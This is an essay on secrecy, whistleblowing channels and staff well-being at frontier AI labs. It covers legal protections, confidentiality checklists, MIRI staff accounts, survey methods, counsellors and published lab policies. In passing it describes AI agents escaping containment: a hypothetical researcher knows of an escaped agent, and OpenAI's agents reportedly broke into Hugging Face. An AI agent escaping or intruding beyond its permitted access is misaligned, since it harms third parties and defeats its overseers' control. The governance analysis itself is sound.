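American whistleblower laws usually don't protect reports to the press or to private groups. Officials can investigate a claim and keep the details confidential, while a journalist or private research group has no general legal duty to do either. This became a public argument in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had allegedly shared information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan quotes Congressman Greg Casar calling the decision "outrageous" and saying it looked like firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures.

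LawAI argues against broad protection because it could be abused. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's methods by hiring someone who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure only when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Officials may be unable to help even an employee who follows the rules. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a lab change course.

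EU law already includes a version of the last resort. A whistleblower there can go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The deadline means she doesn't have to guess when a report has failed. American lawmakers could adopt the same rule without protecting the disclosure of technical details that would help someone copy a method or repeat an attack. This would answer most of LawAI's objections, though a frightened employee could still misjudge what is safe to publish.

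There is a stronger case for protecting reports to a safety group than reports to the press, because a safety group can check technical claims and sign its own NDA. A lab can act without waiting for Congress to allow this, by naming an outside group in its contracts and giving staff permission to approach it.

### A checklist for judging an agreement

Someone who writes, signs or reviews a lab's agreement can ask the following questions. If the answer to any of the first five is "no", the agreement has a serious fault.

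1. Can staff report to any government agency without telling the lab first or asking for its consent?
2. Does that permission cover serious dangers as well as broken laws?
3. Do people keep their vested equity, and an equal chance to sell it, if they refuse to sign an exit agreement or later criticise the lab?
4. Can they tell others that the agreement exists and show it to a lawyer of their own?
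5. Do they keep the right to whistleblower rewards?
6. Does the agreement list what is confidential, such as weights and unpublished methods, instead of covering everything non-public?
7. If it restricts criticism at all, does it exempt true statements about safety and end on a fixed date?
8. Do contractors and outside evaluators get the same exceptions as employees?
9. Can someone who suffers retaliation go to court, or does the agreement force the dispute into private arbitration?
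10. Does the exception for whistleblowing stand next to the restriction, in words an engineer can follow and remember?
11. Does it say whom staff may approach outside the lab if managers and officials fail to act?

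## Measuring and relieving the burden on staff

Even a fair confidentiality agreement leaves staff with secrets to keep. An access list doesn't show how much those secrets burden them, so a lab has to ask. Some of the most detailed public accounts come from a small research institute rather than from the companies that build frontier models.

### What staff at MIRI have described

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent years on mathematical research into making powerful AI safe. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains that an idea for making AI safe might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ideas would. MIRI also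 wanted to spend less time explaining half-finished work.

Another of its reasons concerns how secrecy feels. Researchers had been shying away from ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas were safe to share. In closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a slow approval process, they reported thinking more freely. So a secrecy rule can also relieve people of a worry, provided they can talk openly inside the room. This evidence is thin, because it comes from the managers who chose the policy and includes no figures. MIRI also accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, and called this "a real cost". (A MIRI employee, in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, thought a critic had slightly overstated how much work the institute withheld for fear of speeding up AI.)

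Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes a stricter kind of secrecy from before the formal policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she writes that many colleagues were working on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. She says researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, since the answer might reveal that somebody had a secret project. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. She also says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when advanced AI would arrive, and that such limits on discussion made it hard to talk about the limits themselves.

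Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, followed by months of severe depression. In a follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she writes that MIRI's information security policies contributed to it. Her two essays also mention psychedelic drugs, lost sleep, conflict with people around her and a job that involved thinking about extreme harms from AI. One case with so many possible causes can't show how much the secrecy added, or whether the same rules would hurt anyone else.

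Nate Soares, who ran MIRI when Taylor published these essays, replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He also said that his recollections more or less matched those of a former colleague, who remembered MIRI becoming more secretive but did not remember a ban on knowing in broad terms what others were doing. In response to the follow-up essay, Soares wrote that many of Taylor's claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

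Whatever the exact rule was, a ban on asking is a poor design. It hides only who has a secret project, which is of very little use to an outsider. Letting people say "I'm on something I can't discuss" would reveal almost nothing more, and colleagues could still talk normally about everything else. Taylor also raises a more general problem, that the rules hid the information she would have needed to judge whether they were necessary.

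Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares advised. In the online dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he says the team was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Team members could share their own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. They could hardly tell the two apart, because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about which ideas it came from, and Kwa says this put them off sharing at all. When they did talk to Buck of Redwood Research, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

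Kwa said he felt "annoyed or angry I guess", but secrecy was only one of his complaints. He also thought the team was inexperienced and lacked concrete problems to work on, and he found Soares hard to communicate with. His teammate Jeremy Gillen thought the same secrecy requirements were "basically reasonable" and described a strongly positive experience. Soares replied that he had agreed to advise the team only reluctantly and with limited time, which he thought explained many of the difficulties. The team may also have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. He has said that his agreement left decisions about sharing to one team member's judgement, and that the others may never have learned this.

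### Secrecy, overwork and fear about AI

Accounts from the frontier labs tend to mention secrecy in passing. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He also described working until 11 or midnight most nights, and most weekends, to launch a programming tool while he had a newborn at home. If a survey had found him exhausted that spring, secrecy probably wouldn't have been the main cause.

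Older accounts may also describe conditions that no longer exist. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the company's commercial side, but that this would probably be different now. Transformer dates the labs' clampdown on what staff could publish and post online to around 2022.

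Different kinds of strain need different remedies. Someone who is exhausted needs shorter hours, which a cleared counsellor can't provide. Fear about AI is harder to separate from secrecy, because it is sometimes the reason for the secrecy rules. If a lab tells staff that a careless remark could contribute to a catastrophe, even small talk at a party becomes frightening. Taylor describes something similar, saying that people tried to persuade her she was endangering the world just by talking openly about AI in the abstract.

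These accounts can't show how common these burdens are, because the people who wrote them chose to do so, and someone who still works under a strict agreement can't easily publish a reply or a similar story. A lab can get a fairer picture by surveying all its staff.

### A survey procedure

The survey should cover the four feelings in the model that Slepian and colleagues tested for employers' secrets, and the other likely sources of strain. The wording below is a suggestion. Staff would answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), except where the answer is a quantity.

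| Topic | Example question |
|---|---|
| Isolation outside work | "Keeping work information secret makes me feel cut off from people close to me" |
| Isolation at work | "I avoid some colleagues because of what I know" |
| Stress | "Having to keep this information secret is stressful" |
| Status | "Being trusted with this information makes me feel respected here" |
| Meaning | "Keeping it secret helps with something I think is important" |
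| Preoccupation | "On how many of the past seven days did it come to mind outside work?" |
| Support | "There is someone I'm allowed to talk to about it" |
| Overwork | "How many hours did you work last week?" |
| Fear about AI | "I often worry about the harm AI could do" |

The question on preoccupation is included because, in several studies of personal secrets cited by Slepian and Koch (2021), thinking about a secret predicted harm, but hiding it did not. A lab could also add a question on autonomy. Slepian and colleagues left autonomy out of their model because they expected secrecy both to raise it, by giving people the power that comes with information, and to lower it, by limiting what they may say.

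The survey should never ask staff to describe what they're keeping secret, and it shouldn't have a comment box, because a frustrated engineer could easily type the name of a secret project into it.

#### The comparison group

The lab needs answers from people who do similar jobs without keeping the secret. Even then, it could mistake the effect of overwork for the effect of secrecy. Suppose staff who are working on a launch average 4.3 for stress and everyone else averages 3.0, whether or not they keep secrets. If 80% of people inside compartments and 20% of people outside are working on a launch, those inside will average 4.0 and those outside 3.3. The lab would see a large gap that had nothing to do with secrecy. It can avoid this mistake by comparing people who work similar hours and worry about AI to a similar degree.

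The table's question about stress only makes sense to people with a secret, so the survey should also ask everyone how stressful their job is overall.

The comparison also needs about 250 people in each group. That would give a lab an 80% chance of detecting a gap in isolation of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was the gap between employees who did and didn't have to hide a secret from colleagues. Few compartments are that big, so most labs would have to pool several.

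#### Repeated waves

Surveying the same people every six months makes the survey more sensitive, because it removes stable differences between them. If people's answers correlate at 0.7 from one wave to the next, a lab with about 150 people in each of two groups could detect a difference in how much the groups change. Surveying staff before they join a secret project would be especially useful, because it would show whether they became lonelier after joining or whether the project attracted people who were already lonelier.

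People who find the secrecy unbearable may quit, so a survey of current staff can understate the burden. The lab should ask people who leave the same questions.

#### Outside handling and group size

An outside body, such as a university or a survey firm, should collect the survey answers and give the lab only group averages. It needs a code for each person to link their answers across survey waves, and it should delete the list that connects codes to names as soon as the last wave is over. Its contract should forbid sharing individual answers with anyone at the lab, including the security team and the lawyers. A court could still order it to hand over whatever it has kept, so it should keep little data.

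Reporting survey results only for groups above a minimum size stops managers from working out who said what. Ten respondents is a reasonable minimum, though the exact number is a matter of judgement. The minimum also has to apply to any group whose scores can be worked out by subtracting one result from another. Suppose managers see that a team of 11 averages 3.0 for isolation and that the ten members inside a compartment average 2.7. The team's scores add up to 33 and the compartment's to 27, so the one person outside the compartment must have answered 6.

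Reporting results only for groups of at least ten leaves out the people in the smallest compartments, who may be the loneliest. The outside body can combine all compartments of fewer than ten people and report on them as a single group. If that group scores badly, the lab can offer help to everyone in it without knowing who is struggling.

#### Asking about disclosure

A lab that wants to know whether its remedies reduce disclosure as well as the burden has to ask staff about something that could get them dismissed. A method called randomised response gives them some protection. The lab asks each person whether she has told a work secret to someone without clearance in the past year, and she privately flips a coin before answering. She answers "yes" if it lands heads and honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that she disclosed anything, because the coin may have come up heads.

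The lab can still estimate the overall rate. If a fraction *p* of staff have told someone, the share of "yes" answers will be 0.5 + 0.5*p*. So if 55% say yes, *p* is about 10%. The coin adds a lot of noise, though. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 16%, so this method can only detect large changes.

### Why the answers can't identify leakers

A security team might want to see the individual scores, because isolated staff could be more likely to leak. Suppose five of a lab's 5,000 staff are leakers, and a high isolation score flags 40% of leakers and 20% of everyone else.

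| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 3,996 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,001 | 3,999 | 5,000 |

The lab would flag 1,001 employees, of whom 999 had leaked nothing, and would miss three of the five leakers. A flagged employee would have a 0.2% chance of being a leaker, compared with 0.1% for staff as a whole.

Isolation and leaking are strongly linked in this example, since flagged staff are 2.7 times as likely to leak as the others, but the flag fails because leakers are so rare. Even a much better flag, which marked 80% of leakers and only 5% of other staff, would mark about 254 people, four of them leakers.

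The same scores could still help prevent leaks. If isolation caused the difference, relieving it for all 1,001 people would prevent about a quarter of the lab's leaks. Offering support to the 999 who would never have leaked does no harm, whereas investigating them would hurt them and teach everyone else to hide their loneliness. The most burdened staff would then have the strongest reason to lie in the next wave.

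### Confiding in a permitted person

In *Confiding Secrets and Well-Being* (2019), Michael Slepian and Edythe Moulton-Tetlock studied more than 800 people with more than 10,000 personal secrets between them. People who had confided a secret to a third party felt better able to cope with it, and feeling better able to cope was associated with higher well-being. But they had to hide the secret just as often from the person they were keeping it from. A lab should expect something similar. If Ines, the hypothetical researcher who knows about an escaped AI agent, talks to a cleared colleague, she will still have to dodge questions over dinner, but she may feel less alone with the problem.

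Confiding may not cause all of this benefit. Nguyen and Slepian report that people are more likely to reveal a secret if they have high self-esteem, communicate well and feel close to the listener, and such people might cope better anyway. The study also concerned secrets that people were free to share. It measured the burden of secrets, not whether confiding in one person makes someone less likely to tell others.

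Confiding can also fail. According to Nguyen and Slepian, letting everything out can bring brief relief and then leave people feeling worse. Gaining a new insight into the secret is what helps, and the listener's response may matter most. A kind listener who knows nothing about AI might therefore do little for Ines if she is worried about whether the escape was a fluke. She would need someone who understands the incident well enough to give her an opinion.

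Ines also needs a listener with no stake in the matter. The Association for Psychological Science distinguishes confessing a secret, which can damage a relationship, from confiding it to a neutral third party, which can bring some relief. If Ines helped to set up the failed test, telling her manager would be closer to a confession. A lab should let each employee choose from several permitted listeners, including at least one outside the employee's reporting line.

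Each listener whom staff can confide in is one more person who knows the secret. If everyone leaks at the same rate, adding one listener to a compartment of five raises the expected number of leaks by 20%, so confiding would have to lower the average rate by a sixth to offset the increase. In a compartment of 200, an extra listener adds only 0.5%. For very small compartments, the lab can reduce the risk by choosing a listener who already knows the secret through other work, or by asking staff to leave out technical details that aren't relevant to their worry.

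### Peer groups inside the compartment

When a compartment has more than a few people, they can talk to each other about how the work is affecting them without anyone new learning the secret. The lab can give them an hour every couple of weeks to do this, with no managers in the room and no minutes.

The evidence for such groups is indirect. In a survey of US federal employees whose jobs required secrecy, those who were more sociable at work reported less stress, but this is only a correlation, and the survey did not ask about leaks. MIRI's closed rooms suggest that people value a place where they can speak freely, although researchers went there to work, not for support.

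Peer groups are likely to fail when members share the same blind spot. If everyone in the group helped decide that a safety test was good enough, they may reassure one another when one of them should raise the alarm. Kwa's team could talk to one another for a year and still missed problems that an outsider spotted quickly. The lab could clear one experienced person from another project to join each group. Some people will also find it painful to hear colleagues repeat the same worries every fortnight, so attendance should be voluntary.

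### Cleared counsellors

A counsellor with permission to hear secrets can help staff who don't want to talk in front of colleagues. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from research on confiding, not from any measured fall in burden or leaks.

The main difficulty is getting staff to trust that asking for help is safe. In classified work in the US, some people avoid mental health care because they fear losing their security clearance and perhaps their job. A lab would create the same fear if its security team could see who had visited the counsellor. The counsellor should therefore keep separate records, and the lab should promise in writing that asking for help won't affect anyone's access or promotion. The same document should list any exceptions, such as an immediate threat to someone's life, so that staff know about them before they talk to the counsellor.

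A cheaper option is for the lab to state in its confidentiality agreement that staff may tell any licensed therapist how their work affects them, as long as they leave out technical details. This would be enough for many people, but not for someone whose distress a therapist couldn't understand without those details.

Counselling can do harm if it treats a justified worry as a symptom. Suppose Ines can't sleep because the flaw that let the agent escape still hasn't been fixed. A counsellor who taught her to relax would improve her survey score without reducing the danger. Counsellors at a lab need to know where staff can report a danger, and they should tell anyone who seems to need that channel, whether or not the person also needs therapy.

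### The UK intelligence agencies' staff counsellor

Staff at Britain's intelligence agencies can talk about secret work with a counsellor outside the chain of command. In *Staff Counsellor for the Security and Intelligence Services* (2016), David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that the post dates from 1987 and has no basis in statute. Anyone in the agencies can consult the counsellor about a matter of conscience concerning their service's work, or about a personal grievance or other problem that the agency hasn't resolved internally. Staff in some other departments that work closely with intelligence can consult the counsellor only about matters of conscience connected to their access to intelligence.

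Cameron appointed Julian Miller as counsellor. Miller was a retired deputy national security adviser who had also led the government's intelligence assessments staff, not a therapist. Someone with that background can understand a secret operation and get a hearing from the people who run it, but a junior officer with doubts about the whole system may see him as part of that system.

Cameron's statement has no data on how many people used the service, whether they felt better afterwards or whether it prevented leaks. Failures are easier to find than successes, because nobody hears about an officer who talked to the counsellor and then decided not to leak. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave secrets to a newspaper in 1997, ten years after the counsellor's post began. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an email in 2003 about a plan to spy on United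 Nations delegations before the Iraq war. She later said she hadn't gone to a staff counsellor because she didn't think it would have any practical effect. These cases don't show that the post is useless, but they do suggest that people acting from conscience won't go to a counsellor who can't change anything.

The most useful part of the British design for a lab is that it covers both grievances and concerns of conscience. Ines may not know whether she is angry about how the lab has treated her or worried about the public, and she shouldn't have to decide before she asks for help. A lab with a few thousand staff could share such a counsellor with its rivals to make the counsellor more independent, but someone who knew several companies' secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

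### Stated reasons and end dates

Telling staff why something is secret takes very little effort. Slepian thinks it makes secrecy less harmful, but this view isn't based on any measurement of burden or leaks. Taylor's account is consistent with it, since part of her distress came from rules whose purpose she couldn't check.

Giving staff a reason for secrecy can backfire if they don't believe it. Someone who is told that an incident is secret "for security", but can see that the flaw was fixed months ago, will probably trust the next explanation less. An accurate reason can also add to the burden if it is alarming, particularly for conscientious people. It helps to explain how much harm a slip would do as well as why the rule exists. An engineer who knows that a leak would save a rival about a month has less reason to worry about something she half-said at a conference. If a full explanation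 would reveal the secret, the lab could show it to a few elected staff representatives, who would tell their colleagues whether they found it convincing.

An end date limits how long the burden lasts, but the relief may be small. The best evidence is the comparison of current and former work secrets, in which people felt slightly less isolated by former ones but not detectably less stressed. Kwa says he worries less about sharing most of his old work now that a year of it has produced nothing impressive, which suggests that people relax when they can see that a secret has lost its value. Neither source measured leaks, but an end date shortens the time in which a leak can happen, and an employee who wants to talk about her work may be willing to wait if she knows when she'll be free to.

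Setting an expiry date for a secret only works if the lab sticks to it. A lab that keeps extending its deadlines will disappoint the same people each time, and may be worse off than if it had promised nothing. When a secret expires, the lab should tell everyone who was keeping it, in writing, exactly what they can now discuss. Otherwise the most careful staff will go on keeping it for years.

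## Setting up channels for safety concerns

Counselling and peer groups can make a secret easier to keep, but Ines, the hypothetical researcher who knows about an escaped AI agent, also needs to reach someone who can repair the flaw, warn the company whose server the agent entered, or stop the tests. If the lab wants her to do this without calling a journalist, it has to decide who will hear her concern, how soon they must answer, and where she can go if they do nothing.

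### From the employee to someone who can act

Ines first has to choose whether to give her name. Investigators can question her more easily if she does, but she may stay silent if she has to. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 requires large labs to offer some of their staff an anonymous internal channel. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January lets staff use an "Integrity Line", through which the company can reply to them without learning who they are.

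Software can't keep Ines anonymous if only five people know about the escape, because one of those five must have written the report. To make the channel safe for people in its smallest compartments, a lab should forbid managers from trying to identify anonymous reporters. It should also promise that using the channel never breaks a secrecy rule, even if the person who reads the report isn't cleared for the project.

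Telling a line manager is usually the quickest way to raise a safety concern. OpenAI argues that staff should raise most of these concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. That is reasonable unless the manager is the one who decided to keep the problem secret. In that case, an OpenAI employee can go to the Compliance team, which may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI's policy gives employees no direct route to that committee.

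Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a report that the company has broken its own safety framework goes to the executive in charge of the framework, or to the president if the report is about that executive. Both work under the same chief executive. A lab could easily fix this by letting staff write to a board member who isn't an executive.

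Ines also needs to know when she will get an answer. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, where it promises only to tell the employee when its review is over. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits the company with the deadlines but doesn't mention this gap. So if Ines reported that her lab had broken a law by hiding the escape, she would have a deadline. If she reported that the next test could go the same way, she wouldn't. (AIWI adds that SB 53 requires monthly updates during some investigations, and that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention them.)

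Thirty days is too long to wait for an answer about a system that is still running. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks of the first alert, so an answer after thirty days could have come too late. A lab might promise a decision within a day if the danger is continuing and within a month otherwise.

The answer to a safety concern should explain who made the decision and why. OpenAI's review aims only to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, so an employee who disagrees with their decision may learn only that they had enough information.

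An employee who disagrees with a lab's decision on her safety concern probably can't appeal it. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it examined zero out of ten for a right of appeal, and AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's newer policy. A lab could create an appeal process by naming a technically competent person who took no part in the original decision and can see the relevant logs. If the appeal fails, the lab should tell the employee which outside bodies she may approach.

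### Whether internal channels reduce outside disclosure

No published study seems to have measured whether a good internal channel reduces leaks to the press. The largest study of such channels, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), looked at fines and lawsuits instead. It analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, and did not include the text of the reports. Stubben and Welch measured how many reports each firm received, how detailed they were and how often managers looked at them. They compared the number of reports with later fines and lawsuits, controlling for other differences between firms.

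Firms with more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 reporting systems. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

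Better management might explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits, since firms with weaker governance in the same data used their reporting systems less. Still, the study is good evidence against the fear that a rise in reports means a company is getting worse.

The study tells us less about leaks. Its 2018 version found no association between the use of internal systems and outside reports to regulators, so heavier internal use didn't seem to make outside reports more or less likely. The researchers didn't count disclosures to journalists. Most reports were also quite unlike Ines's, since 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety.

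Many whistleblowers go outside their company after trying to resolve the problem internally. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 22 of them insiders, who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers had dismissed their complaints, insisted that the practice was legal or told them to follow orders. The SEC reported in 2021 that three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter at work, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

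All of these people ended up outside, however, so the figures can't show how many outside reports a better channel would have prevented.

In 1992 an engineer named George Galatis began to object that the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was moving too much hot fuel into its storage pool at once. The plant's owner ignored him. He petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1995 and appeared on the cover of *Time* in 1996. That October the commission ordered the owner to draw up a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent monitor to oversee it. The commission lifted the order in 1999, once it was satisfied with the changes. The monitor surveyed staff and reviewed how managers handled concerns, but nobody measured leaks. The owner also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because it needed the commission's permission to restart its reactors.

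Aviation went further by putting the channel outside the employer. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but their company had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

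NASA has received more than two million reports this way, which suggests that people trust the scheme. But these reports are its main measure, and because they are voluntary, they don't show how often incidents happen or whether the scheme prevents leaks. Pilots also mostly report honest mistakes, whereas Ines would be accusing her employer of hiding something. The design would better suit reports of near misses that other labs could learn from, such as a test environment that almost failed.

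A channel can also do harm if reports lead to nothing. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on channels in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the researchers consider usual. They warn that such systems can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. The experiment did not study leaks, but an employee who reports a danger and sees nothing change may well conclude that only outside pressure works.

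### What five labs have published

OpenAI has published the fullest whistleblowing policy of the major labs. The table's information about Google DeepMind and xAI comes mostly from their answers in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and from its companion review, *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Meta isn't in that survey, so its row also draws on the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

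| Lab | What is public | Safety concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Protected reports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy (January 2026) | Any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Yes, with two-way messages | Government bodies, without telling OpenAI first |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework (December 2025) | Breaches of the framework; unpublished policies cover other matters | Yes, through a NAVEX system | Broad protection, by its own account in 2025 |
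| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; detailed policies are internal | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, and other credible concerns (2025) | Yes | Broad protection, by its own account in 2025 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, which refers to an unpublished policy (2025) | Breaches of safety commitments and poor risk management (2026) | Yes | Scored zero for reports to AI safety bodies (2026) |
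| xAI | No policy (2025) | Breaches of law only (2025) | Yes, but without specified technical safeguards (2025) | Regulators only (2025) |

Labs can overstate how well they protect staff who raise concerns. In 2025 OpenAI told the institute that it fully protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its current policy discusses disclosure to the media or civil society only in an appendix on EU law.

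A good policy may also have little effect in practice. Meta's score for provisions specific to AI safety rose from zero out of ten in November 2025 to eight in July 2026. But the Future of Life Institute found that Meta was undermining its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a fine of $50,000 each time she breaks the agreement.

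### Outside evaluators and auditors

A lab can approve an outside recipient for safety concerns who understands its technology. The obvious candidates are the independent organisations that already test its models, such as METR, a non-profit that has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. An embedded evaluator would work inside the lab, with the kind of employee-like access that OpenAI has promised. Someone who can already read the lab's logs could check Ines's story without her taking documents out of the building.

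Some evaluators are more independent than others. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties with METR or with the British and American government testing bodies, though it gives all its evaluators free use of its models for testing. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and says the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. It also publishes its own summaries of their findings and has the final say over those summaries. OpenAI requires evaluators to get its approval before they publish results of pre-release tests. METR has published under those terms and reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

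An evaluator that needs permission to publish could still advise Ines, but it could do little if the lab ignored them both. Its contract should therefore allow it to report an unresolved danger to a regulator. The lab should also put in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator and about what, especially now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.

An outside auditor could check whether a lab answered its staff's concerns on time and whether the people who raised them still work there, but it would be poorly placed to receive new concerns unless its contract gave staff a way to reach it. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to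 hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The accord is voluntary, and Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that companies in a voluntary scheme share only what they want to. Koch helps run AIWI, so this essay and AIWI's reviews of company policies come from the same campaign.

An employee who only wants to know whether her worry is reasonable may not need an evaluator. She could use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. Ines might find it hard to describe the escape without revealing such information, but the service could suit someone with a more general question, such as how thorough a type of safety test should be.

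### Employee letters and public resignations

Staff who don't trust the official channels can protest in public without revealing secrets. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pressure from researchers has changed company decisions. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped persuade the company to work with lawmakers on regulation. OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. Researchers have this influence partly because they are hard to replace. A contractor who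 tests models has much less influence and so depends more on a formal channel.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026), Coxon then posted a seven-part thread, alongside a newspaper interview, accusing both labs of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly supported the substance of the accusation but said that the risk from current models was low. Curi reports that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Anthropic did not respond to SecureWorld's request for comment.

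It isn't clear whether Coxon tried an internal channel first. Doing so might not have helped, because Coxon objected to the whole company's strategy, and a compliance team that can get a flaw fixed still can't stop the race to build more powerful models.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that staff who can criticise a lab openly will feel less need to talk to reporters in secret. Researchers at the leading labs already speak fairly freely on social media, yet *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Open criticism can't replace a leak when the concern is about something secret, such as an unreleased model.

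Narrow reporting channels may also encourage leaks. In July 2025, anonymous insiders gave Business Insider documents about xAI's request that more than 200 employees record their faces to train its chatbot, Grok. They worried about how the company might use the recordings. xAI's whistleblowing policy covered only breaches of law, so it may not have applied to their concern, because such uses could well have been legal.

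The labs have some fair objections to wider channels. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and said that its technology has implications for national security. No lab could stop a launch every time one researcher objected, and OpenAI tells staff that it won't resolve every concern to their satisfaction, since people can disagree about safety in good faith.

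Stubben and Welch list further risks that apply to any company. An employee about to be dismissed might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection, anonymous reports might replace useful conversations, and a court could demand the records. A lab can limit the first risk by screening reports quickly. None of these risks is a good reason to leave an employee's serious concern unanswered.

### Signs that a channel exists only on paper

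A channel that receives no reports may be failing. Compliance officers told the researchers who studied NAVEX's data that many executive teams aimed for zero reports. A company can easily reach that target by not telling staff that the system exists or by making them uncomfortable about using it, as the researchers point out in an article for NAVEX Global (2018).

Both seem to happen at AI labs. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said of the reporting procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. People who distrust their employer may be more likely to talk to a group like AIWI, so these accounts can't show how common the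 problem is.

Staff have some reason to fear retaliation if they report concerns internally. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. These cases show that reporting internally doesn't keep people safe, although a high share is expected because most whistleblowers start that way.

Secrecy about the channel is another bad sign, since a reporting policy contains no trade secrets. When AIWI asked labs to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. But publishing a policy doesn't prove much. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of OpenAI's first policy was public relations, because the company released it after the row over its exit agreements.

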